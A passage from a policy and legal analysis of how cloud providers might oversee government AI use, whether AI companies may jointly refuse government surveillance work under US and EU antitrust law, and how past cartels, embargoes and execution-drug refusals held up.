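Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. If 10 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs broke a rule and the software classified 95 percent of each group correctly, it would flag nine or ten of the offending jobs and about 50 legitimate ones.

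Microsoft's review supports part of this. In its own records, the company found evidence of storage consumption and use of AI services, which is the kind of information Heim and colleagues expected a cloud company to have. That evidence was enough to confirm a specific allegation but hadn't been enough to raise one.

The scheme assumes that the customer is a company and the state is the regulator, so most of it needs rethinking if the state is the customer.

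The first problem is that the cloud company would be reporting the government to itself. A department is unlikely to act on a report that its own intelligence agency broke Amazon's terms. An independent regulator, a court or a legislative committee might, if its members had clearance to see the evidence. The scheme works better when the customer is a foreign government, because the cloud company's home government can then act as regulator. The US government could in principle have ordered Microsoft to cut off Israel's Unit 8200, though it could also have pressured Microsoft to keep serving the unit.

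Cloud companies would also lose legal backing. Heim and colleagues point out that these companies can enforce their own terms of service without waiting for regulation, but a government with enough buying power can negotiate those terms away, as Israel reportedly did. Their American example of regulation was a 2023 executive order that began to require cloud companies to report on foreign customers, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

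The scheme could also miss a government's use of AI because it finds frontier training by looking for customers with tens of thousands of accelerators. By the estimate given earlier, a government could serve an open-weight model to 1.7 million staff with about 1,280. Surveillance using that many accelerators wouldn't stand out from a large company's customer service. A government could also divide the work among several clouds. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, but note that doing so might raise antitrust problems.

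Some chips have a protected area that could still help, because it lets a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the data. A ministry might use it to prove to a cloud company that every request had passed through an agreed filter. But the ministry would have to be willing to give the proof, and nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. The same hardware also makes it harder for a cloud company to see what an unwilling customer is doing.

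States can also compel cloud companies to help them. Heim and colleagues cite American intelligence orders in 2022 that required Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist national intelligence work. If a cloud company collects detailed records to oversee its customers, its own government may demand those records.

### Would a cloud company refuse its own government?

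A company as large as Amazon could afford to lose a ministry as a customer. Its cloud business earned $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500 million a day. The entire Nimbus contract, which Amazon shares with Google and which runs for years, is worth less than that business earns in two and a half days.

A cloud company would risk more than a model developer by angering its home government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has shown that officials may respond to a refusal by targeting a company's other business, and a cloud company has much more other business to target. Cloud companies also need government approval for data centres and mergers. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and model developers.

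Those partnerships don't make the cloud companies reliable allies of a developer that refuses, either. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, but a warning from Amazon's chief executive reportedly led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's rivals, so it can keep a government's business after the government drops Claude. Heim and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that financial ties would tempt a cloud company to cover up a developer's violations.

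Microsoft says it applies its rule against mass surveillance of civilians in every country. But the customer it refused was a foreign military, and it did so after months of pressure from employees and the press and kept most of that customer's business. Microsoft has since joined the suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks, where journalists would find it harder to learn what a military unit was storing and employees would risk prosecution for telling them.

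A cloud company's refusal would do the most damage if it came suddenly and covered everything. An agency may have hundreds of systems in one cloud, including payroll and email, and moving them all takes much longer than copying recordings. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested replacements, but an agency whose cloud account had closed would have nothing running while it moved. The threat is therefore powerful, but poorly suited to a dispute about one use. Shutting down payroll to stop a surveillance project would harm people who had nothing to do with the project, and the government could call the shutdown sabotage with some justification.

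A government that expects such a dispute can run the contested work on its own machines. A large intelligence agency can afford to buy the 1,280 chips in the earlier estimate for a single project. If those machines ran an open-weight model, only a chip maker's refusal would still affect the work, and the effect would take years to appear.

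## May AI companies lawfully refuse a government together?

A government that loses one vendor usually turns to another, so companies that object to the same use might try refusing together. In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to do this, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models gives their makers leverage only "if it is exercised collectively". The article doesn't discuss antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of agreement among competitors, including group boycotts, in which they agree not to deal with a particular customer or supplier.

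### Refusing alone and refusing by agreement

American law lets a company refuse customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a soap maker had refused to supply dealers who cut its prices. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and announce in advance whom it will refuse. The Court made an exception for companies trying to create or keep a monopoly, which a model developer with several strong rivals is unlikely to be doing. Anthropic therefore did not need permission to refuse surveillance work. Its restrictions were part of a contract with the Pentagon, but courts are usually lenient about limits agreed between a seller and a buyer.

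Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove that an agreement existed and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

Competitors can make an agreement without writing anything down or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, asking them to impose the same conditions on rival cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if they all joined. The Court inferred an agreement from what they did next.

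Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company had its own reasons not to expand. Since then, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Otherwise, the court dismisses the case before they can demand the companies' internal messages.

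Courts still disagree about which facts are enough to let an antitrust suit proceed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) compares two cases about casino hotels that set room rates with shared software. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a suit against hotels in Atlantic City, partly because each allegedly knew that its rivals were giving the software private data. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas hotels.

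### When is a group boycott automatically illegal?

Courts judge most agreements among competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the standard example.

Only some group boycotts are automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office supply shop without explanation. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed.

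A year later the Court considered a case against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers checking claims. It said that automatic condemnation was mainly for cases in which powerful firms press suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. The dentists still lost under the rule of reason. The harm was obvious enough that the Court needed no detailed study of the market, and it rejected their argument that the refusal protected patients.

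AI companies that jointly refused a government wouldn't be trying to exclude a competitor, so under these two cases they could expect a court to apply the rule of reason. A later case, about a group of lawyers who stopped working for a city, suggests that a court would not.

### The lawyers who refused the District of Columbia

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is the closest precedent, because the customer was a government. Washington, D.C., paid the lawyers to defend poor people in the city's criminal courts. According to the oral argument, the city offered $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. In September 1983, about 90 percent of the roughly 100 lawyers who handled most of these cases stopped taking new ones. Within ten days officials thought the system was close to collapse, and the city raised the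 rate to $35.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, ordered the lawyers not to do it again. They challenged the order, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that:

- they had made a "naked" restraint of price and output, meaning one that served no joint project;
- their social justifications, such as better defence for the poor, did not make it any less unlawful;
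- wanting to change the government's policy did not protect them;
- the FTC did not have to prove that they had market power.

Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors to choose from. If a joint refusal is illegal per se, the companies that take part can't defend themselves by arguing that the government had other vendors.

All nine justices agreed that the boycott had no immunity, but three thought the FTC should have had to prove more. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that the city could have ended the boycott at any time by requiring lawyers to take the cases. The Defense Production Act may give the Pentagon a similar power over AI companies, and his argument would help them if a future court adopted it.

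### Political boycotts and the safety defence

The First Amendment protects some boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the state could not make them pay for losses caused by their peaceful boycott. A federal appeals court had reached a similar result under the Sherman Act in *Missouri v. NOW* (1980). The National Organization for Women had persuaded groups not to hold conventions in states that hadn't ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, and Missouri sued because its hotels were losing business.

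AI companies could say that they too were acting for a political cause, and at a cost to themselves. But the residents of Claiborne County and the convention organisers were customers, not competitors agreeing to limit what they sold. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the lawyers from the Claiborne County residents because the lawyers were seeking an economic advantage for themselves, which they did not deny. It also said that every joint refusal to do business has an expressive element, so an exception for expressive boycotts would leave a "gaping hole" in antitrust law.

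Competitors also can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

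Lower courts have occasionally been more willing to consider justifications for a joint refusal. When chiropractors sued the American Medical Association for telling doctors not to work with them, the Seventh Circuit allowed a defence based on care for patients. The association had to show that its concern was genuine and reasonable, that it was the main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. It failed on the last point and lost in 1990.

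No court appears to have decided whether AI companies may refuse a government together, so the four results below are predictions.

### Identical policies, adopted separately

Companies do not make an agreement by copying a policy that a rival has published. Suppose Google, OpenAI and SpaceX each adopt Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, word for word, within a week of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Each could give its own reasons, such as keeping its staff or reassuring customers abroad.

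The government would reply that a company rarely turns down a large contract if it expects a rival to take it. If three companies refused at once, they may have had assurances from one another. Lawyers would look for messages, meetings and conditional promises.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that Altman told his staff in February that OpenAI was seeking a contract with the limits Anthropic wanted, and that he hoped for a solution that would work for other companies. He could lawfully ask the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. If Google and xAI had promised him that they would hold out until the Pentagon did so, the companies would have had an agreement.

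A lawsuit over slowing AI development, rather than refusing a government, may show how much public statements can prove about an agreement between companies. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the four men's companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

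The plaintiffs can argue that Amodei's essay, like the cinema chain's letter, invited competitors to join a plan that would work only if they all took part. The companies can answer that publicly endorsing an idea doesn't commit anyone to act on it, and that each had its own reasons to slow down after the summer's security incidents.

Refusal policies that companies adopt separately are probably lawful, even if identical. The legal risk grows if a company says it will refuse only if the others do. A company can reduce this risk by deciding alone, recording its own reasons and not discussing the decision with competitors.

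### A published industry standard

Suppose a trade association publishes a standard under which developers should not let anyone use their models to profile a whole population without warrants. Members may adopt or ignore it.

A standard like this can help competition. Buyers learn what a vendor's promise means, small companies can use a text they couldn't afford to write, and each developer still makes its own decision. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, one respondent thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law.

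Another warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Supreme Court heard such a case in *Allied Tube* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They won the vote by four but lost in court. The Court held that they could not claim immunity just because many governments turn the code into law. The engineers' ban on bidding was also a professional standard.

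The legality of a shared standard would depend heavily on what happens to a company that doesn't comply. Courts would probably uphold a voluntary standard written in an open process. But if the association expelled companies for selling to the Pentagon, and membership gave them access to something they needed, the standard would work much like a boycott. Even without a penalty, members who promised one another to follow the standard would have made a pact.

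John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, thinks the companies that want to slow AI development chose the wrong argument. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he says they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a consequence. A surveillance standard could similarly list the checks a lawful project must pass, such as an independent audit. If officials refused those checks, each vendor would decide for itself whether to sell.

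### A pact not to supply surveillance

In the third arrangement, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX sign an agreement not to supply a model for mass domestic surveillance. An auditor checks that they comply, and a company that breaks the agreement pays a penalty.

The government could treat this as a repeat of the lawyers' boycott. Competitors have agreed to limit what they sell, no joint product requires the limit, and they are using it to make a government accept their terms. The auditor and the penalty that make the pact credible also help prove that it exists. Felstead likewise argues that commitment, verification and consequences for defectors are evidence of an agreement to pause AI development.

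The AI companies could reasonably argue that their case differs from the lawyers' because the lawyers wanted more money, while the AI companies would be giving up revenue. They would still compete on price, quality and every permitted use. None would be trying to exclude a rival, so a court could follow the dentists' case and apply the rule of reason. The companies might add that people who trust AI buy more of it.

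The government would dispute the claim that companies gain nothing from a pact to refuse. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival. A pact removes that risk, which is a kind of economic advantage. The argument about trust is also weak, because any one company can win customers who care about surveillance by advertising its own refusal.

The companies also could not easily defend a joint refusal by arguing that mass surveillance is already illegal. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that even if the copying was unlawful, the designers could not set up a private system to punish it. By the same reasoning, competitors can't jointly refuse to sell in order to stop officials from breaking the law, because that is a job for the courts.

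The pact would therefore probably be illegal. A court might hold it illegal per se, as it would if the companies also demanded better prices, or reach the same result after a short inquiry under the rule of reason. The companies' best hope is that judges would distinguish withholding labour for higher pay from declining to help surveil the population, a distinction the Supreme Court did not have to consider in 1990.

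Felstead thinks a pause is easier to defend if each company makes a separate contract with the same independent auditor. The surveillance pact could use this structure too, but it would still be vulnerable if each company signed because it knew the others were signing.

An illegal pact could be expensive for its members. The federal government can sue for three times its losses when an antitrust violation injures its business or property. If the pact made the Pentagon spend an extra $40 million (an invented figure) on a system of its own, and a court accepted this as an injury, the damages would be $120 million, and the government could collect all of it from a single member. The Justice Department can also prosecute Section 1 violations as crimes, though it mostly does so for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets.

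If the companies lost the case, a court would normally forbid the agreement, as the FTC did with the lawyers, and each company could still refuse to sell on its own. But judges would be suspicious if all four kept refusing in exactly the same way, and a company that had joined mainly because its rivals did might now take the contract.

### Lobbying together for a law

The companies could instead jointly ask Congress to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance. The Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Competitors may therefore lobby together even if the law they want would restrict competition. The exception is sham lobbying, in which competitors use the process itself to harm a rival and don't care about the outcome.

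Opponents could say that such a law would protect the companies from newer competitors willing to do the work. That is a good reason for Congress to scrutinize the bill, but it doesn't make the lobbying illegal.

The companies may not withhold supply together while they wait for Congress to act. The FTC's order left the lawyers in Washington free to publicise their cause and lobby the city for higher fees. Joint lobbying is lawful and costs a company little, but on its own it restricts the government only if Congress passes the law the companies want.

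### Europe and foreign customers

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. The EU's highest court has held that a single meeting at which rivals exchange sensitive plans can be enough. Similar behaviour does not prove coordination if it has another plausible explanation, so policies that companies set independently would probably be safe in Europe too.

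An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include respect for human rights among the aims of a sustainability agreement, and they treat open, voluntary standards fairly leniently. A surveillance standard might qualify, but a binding pact to limit supply would be much harder to defend because regulators could argue that its object was to restrict competition. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

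European law also prohibits companies from agreeing to be less careful. Clubic reports that the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies might face a similar case if they jointly promised to accept "any lawful use" so that none could win customers by offering stricter limits.

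In a European dispute, the customer and the enforcer can be different bodies. If companies refused a French ministry, the European Commission could investigate them without answering to that ministry, whereas in the United States the Justice Department and the Pentagon both answer to the president.

American companies that jointly refuse a foreign government face less antitrust risk at home, because a 1982 statute keeps most conduct that harms only foreign buyers outside the Sherman Act. That country's competition law may still apply.

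### The argument over a waiver in 2026

Most of the recent debate concerns agreements to share safety information or to slow development, not refusals to supply a government. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter useful cooperation. Just Security found evidence of this at AI companies, where lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival, even about security.

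The agencies had made the uncertainty worse. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026, four days before Trump's ban on Anthropic. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told them that the main question should be whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by limiting output or suppressing innovation. By July the agencies had issued no new guidelines.

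In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies don't all agree that they need an exemption. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

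Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, speaking for himself, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

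Officials from the previous administration agreed with Ferguson that no exemption was necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert thought the engineers' case arguably bars officials from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

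David Lawrence, a former policy director of the division, offered the companies their most useful theory. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restraints necessary to a legitimate joint project. His argument might cover a delay that gives companies time to finish a shared safety test. It fits a refusal to supply surveillance less well, because that refusal isn't part of any joint project and is meant to keep a certain product off the market for good.

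### Getting permission in advance

Companies can reduce the risk before they act, though nearly every way of doing so requires the government's cooperation.

| Route | Who has to agree | What the companies get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law banning the use | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | They obey a law and need no pact | It has to pass |
| A statutory exemption | The same | Immunity for whatever the law describes | Enforcers oppose it |
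| A business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion | The Justice Department or the FTC | A statement of how the agency views the plan | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody | Single instead of triple damages for joint research | A bare refusal to sell isn't research |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president's delegates and the attorney general | A defence against antitrust suits | It must serve national defence |

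Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Congress could forbid a use of AI even if the Pentagon wants it, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The reported provisions would not let companies refuse a customer together.

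Guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably protect companies that share information, but not companies that agree to refuse a customer. In 2014 the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By analogy, AI companies might be able to warn one another that a customer was using stolen accounts to evade their safeguards. The 2014 statement wouldn't help them if they then agreed on which customers to drop. Woodward has alluded to the statement as a possible model, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle questions about output or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in the existing statutes, including the research act.

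The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors. Officials must find that a threat to national defence justifies the agreement, and they supervise the meetings. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic.

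An administration might sponsor such an agreement to keep advanced models away from a hostile state. It seems very unlikely to sponsor one to help companies refuse its own armed forces, and even if it did, it could later withdraw its approval.

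## Do joint supply restrictions hold?

If AI companies found a lawful way to refuse together, each would still have to keep refusing while the government offered its contract to the others. The same problem arises in cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit output, and in embargoes and export controls. The closest private example is drug makers' refusal to supply drugs for American executions, which helped delay many of them for years.

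### Why members defect

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard model, in which n identical firms charge an agreed price and split a profit of π in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts that price takes all the customers and earns the whole of π once. The others retaliate by selling at cost for ever, so nobody earns a profit again.

Whether a firm cheats depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar it will earn next period. At δ = 0.9, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents now. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns

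(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

and a firm that cheats earns π. Keeping to the agreement therefore pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. As the number of firms grows, each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more of the others' sales to take.

Collusion also depends on how often the firms compete. If they discount the future at 10 percent a year and compete for customers every year, δ is about 0.91, which is high enough for eight firms to sustain collusion. If they compete for one contract every five years, δ is about 0.62, which is too low even for three firms. A government that awards a few large contracts is therefore harder to collude against than many customers who buy every day.

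Companies that jointly refuse a use are less able to deter defection than cartel members are. Cartel members earn more by sticking together, but vendors that refuse give up sales in return for a good reputation, contented staff or a clear conscience. Suppose each vendor values these benefits at 2 a month, and the contract would bring a profit of 10 a month (both figures are invented). If the others responded to a defection by competing the profit away, the defector would gain 10 once and lose 2 a month for ever. Vendors with a monthly discount factor of at least 0.8 would then keep refusing. But accreditation and integration tend to keep a contract with the vendor that already has it. A defector that kept the contract would earn 10 every month, so a vendor would gain more by defecting than by refusing, however patient it was.

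The threat of retaliation is also hard to believe. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation must be in the firms' own interest once one of them has cheated. To punish a vendor that agreed to supply surveillance, the others would have to offer surveillance too. A company that had refused out of conviction wouldn't do that.

A cartel can often survive an outsider that has little capacity, because most customers still have to pay the cartel's higher price. But a joint refusal by AI vendors can fail completely if one outsider has a good enough model, because a single large developer can easily afford the chips to serve a whole government department.

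### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of large groups of cartels and adds nineteen industry case studies covering fifty cartel episodes. The average cartel duration in the large studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades. These figures cover only cartels known to prosecutors or historians, which may differ from those that stayed secret.

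Secret cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartel episodes in the case studies, although economists have traditionally expected it to destroy cartels. New competitors broke up just over a third, and members' failure to agree on new terms broke up about a quarter. Wars and legal action ended most of the others. Cheating looks more important in the larger samples, where it accounts for 24 to 59 percent of collapses, but those figures also include open disagreements.

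Successful cartels work hard to monitor their members. Some sold everything through a joint agency. Europe's cardboard producers regularly reported their orders, output and sales to a Swiss company, Fides, which combined the figures and sent back totals. Punishing members seems to work less well. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse.

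If refusals resemble cartels in this respect, developers outside the group threaten a joint refusal more than secret cheating by its members does. A joint refusal can also fail because a large producer never joins. In 1990, makers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, tried to fix its price, but one major producer refused to cooperate and the attempt was over by November. A joint refusal in February 2026 would have required xAI to reverse its earlier decision to accept the Pentagon's terms.

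### Embargoes and export controls

States can make it a crime to violate a joint supply restriction, but companies can't. Vorrath (2024), in *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*, notes that the United Nations has imposed arms embargoes more often than any other type of sanction. When the Security Council orders one, every state is legally required to obey it and to make the companies in its territory obey it too.

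Moore (2010), in *Arming the Embargoed*, concludes that arms-exporting states have systematically violated nearly every embargo. Bove and Bohmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, describe official violations as rare and involving only a few states. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one willing exporter is enough to violate an embargo that all the others respect. Bove and Bohmelt also found that arms imports rise in countries next to an embargoed war zone, which suggests that exporters send weapons to the neighbours and let others carry them across the border.

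DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, looked for signs of embargo violations in share prices. They identified 18 events that suddenly intensified or eased the fighting in eight countries under embargo, and measured how the shares of 153 arms makers moved in the three days around each event. When the fighting gets worse, a company that obeys the embargo should lose value, because the embargo will probably last longer, while a company that sells illegally should gain.

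When a war intensified, shares in companies in countries with little corruption fell by 0.4 percentage points more than expected, while shares in companies in highly corrupt countries rose by over 1 percent. The same pattern appeared in 13 of the 18 events. The method depends on investors knowing about illegal sales, and it can't distinguish a company that breaks an embargo itself from one that sells to a middleman who does. But the fall in share prices in less corrupt countries is good evidence that the embargoes kept companies there out of the market.

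DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that a typical violator made $1 million to $3 million a year from each conflict. In their model, violators earn this much partly because law-abiding competitors have left the market. A joint refusal by AI vendors would create the same incentive, because the more vendors refused, the more the government would have to offer those that remained.

South Africa shows how far a determined buyer can get under an embargo that lasts decades. The Security Council asked states to stop arming the apartheid government in 1963 and made the embargo mandatory in 1977. By then the country had a state arms company, Armscor, founded in 1968. South Africa developed long-range artillery with help from the engineer Gerald Bull, whose company illegally sent it shells, and became an arms exporter. It had more trouble with combat aircraft. It could not buy new fighters, so it rebuilt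 its old French Mirages with Israeli help. A government cut off by AI vendors might likewise do well at routine work with open-weight models but fall behind where it needs the newest technology.

Nuclear technology is harder to make than guns, and fewer countries sell it. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, seven supplier countries began to agree common export rules. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus and apply the rules through their own laws. These rules did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from buying parts in Europe for his country's bomb programme, or from later selling the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main condition for nuclear trade. The rules have probably slowed other countries,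 but their effect is hard to separate from that of treaties, inspections and American security guarantees.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. American toolmakers feared that Japanese and Dutch competitors would take the business, so the US government pressed Japan and the Netherlands to join, and both introduced controls in 2023. That summer Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chip maker SMIC had apparently produced on older Dutch machines. The restriction on the newest machines from the Dutch company ASML has been harder to evade, because no other company makes them and ASML can't export them without a Dutch government licence.

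### The drug makers and the death penalty

Until 2010 most American states that carried out executions injected prisoners with three drugs, starting with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira was its only American manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *Demise of a death drug* (2011) explains that the company could no longer make the drug in the United States and planned to make it in Italy. Italian authorities demanded assurances that nobody would use it for capital punishment. Hospira couldn't give them, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental altogether. So the first break in supply came from a foreign government's condition rather than a company's protest.

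States looked abroad for execution drugs. The ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior* describes one supplier, Dream Pharma, as an office in west London behind a driving academy. It sold drugs to six states before Britain banned such exports. In December 2011 the European Union began to require permission to export thiopental, pentobarbital and similar anaesthetics, so that officials could stop sales for executions. This gave legal backing to European companies that wanted to refuse, and those that didn't could lose their licence to export. Gibson and Lain (2015) argue that international norms against the death penalty thus entered the United States through the market, even though American courts had not adopted them.

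Many states switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold from American factories that European export rules did not cover. Lundbeck objected in a letter to Oklahoma, but told Scientific American, in *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*, that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that". Manufacturers usually sell to wholesalers, who sell to pharmacies and hospitals, so the maker doesn't choose the final customer. In July 2011 Lundbeck stopped using ordinary wholesalers for the drug and began reviewing each order and making buyers promise not to pass it on, so that it could choose who received it.

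Other manufacturers introduced similar controls. The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015) reports that at least a dozen companies opposed the use of their products in executions by March 2015, when the American firm Akorn joined them. Pfizer followed in May 2016. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) notes that Pfizer had never been known to supply executions, but had acquired the drugs when it bought Hospira. According to the campaign group Reprieve, in *Drug sales to American executioners blocked*, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had by then blocked their sale for executions.

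By 2023, some makers of medical equipment had also banned its use in executions. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Some Medical Supply Manufacturers Ban Use of IV Equipment* names Baxter, B. Braun, Fresenius Kabi and Johnson & Johnson, which make items such as catheters, syringes and IV bags.

This many companies could all keep refusing to supply execution drugs because the sales were worth almost nothing. An execution uses a few grams of a drug, and the country carried out a few dozen executions a year. Refusing hurt Pfizer less than one bad news story would have. Reprieve adds that a company without controls risked becoming the states' regular supplier, with its name attached to botched executions and the lawsuits that followed. The last supplier got the most blame, not the largest gain as in the standard model, so each new refusal gave the remaining companies another reason to join.

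### How the states got around it

Executions fell sharply in the years after Hospira left, but they had been falling already.

| Year | Executions in the United States | Supply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | No shortage |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental running out |
| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer joins the refusal |
| 2024 | 25 | First execution with nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | Several states have new supplies or methods |
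| 2026, to November | 39 | The same |

The number of executions fell by about 7 percent a year from 1999 to 2010 and by about 13 percent a year from 2010 to 2016. The refusals may have sped up the decline, but juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and courts stopped some executions for other reasons. Law professor Eric Berger finds that executions stopped in many states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court let states use almost any method they liked. State officials and the Court's conservative justices blamed death penalty opponents for the halts.

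Some states tried other drugs, including the sedative midazolam. According to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*, prisoners in Arizona and Oklahoma twisted on the gurney for several minutes after receiving it. The Supreme Court upheld its use 5–4 in 2015.

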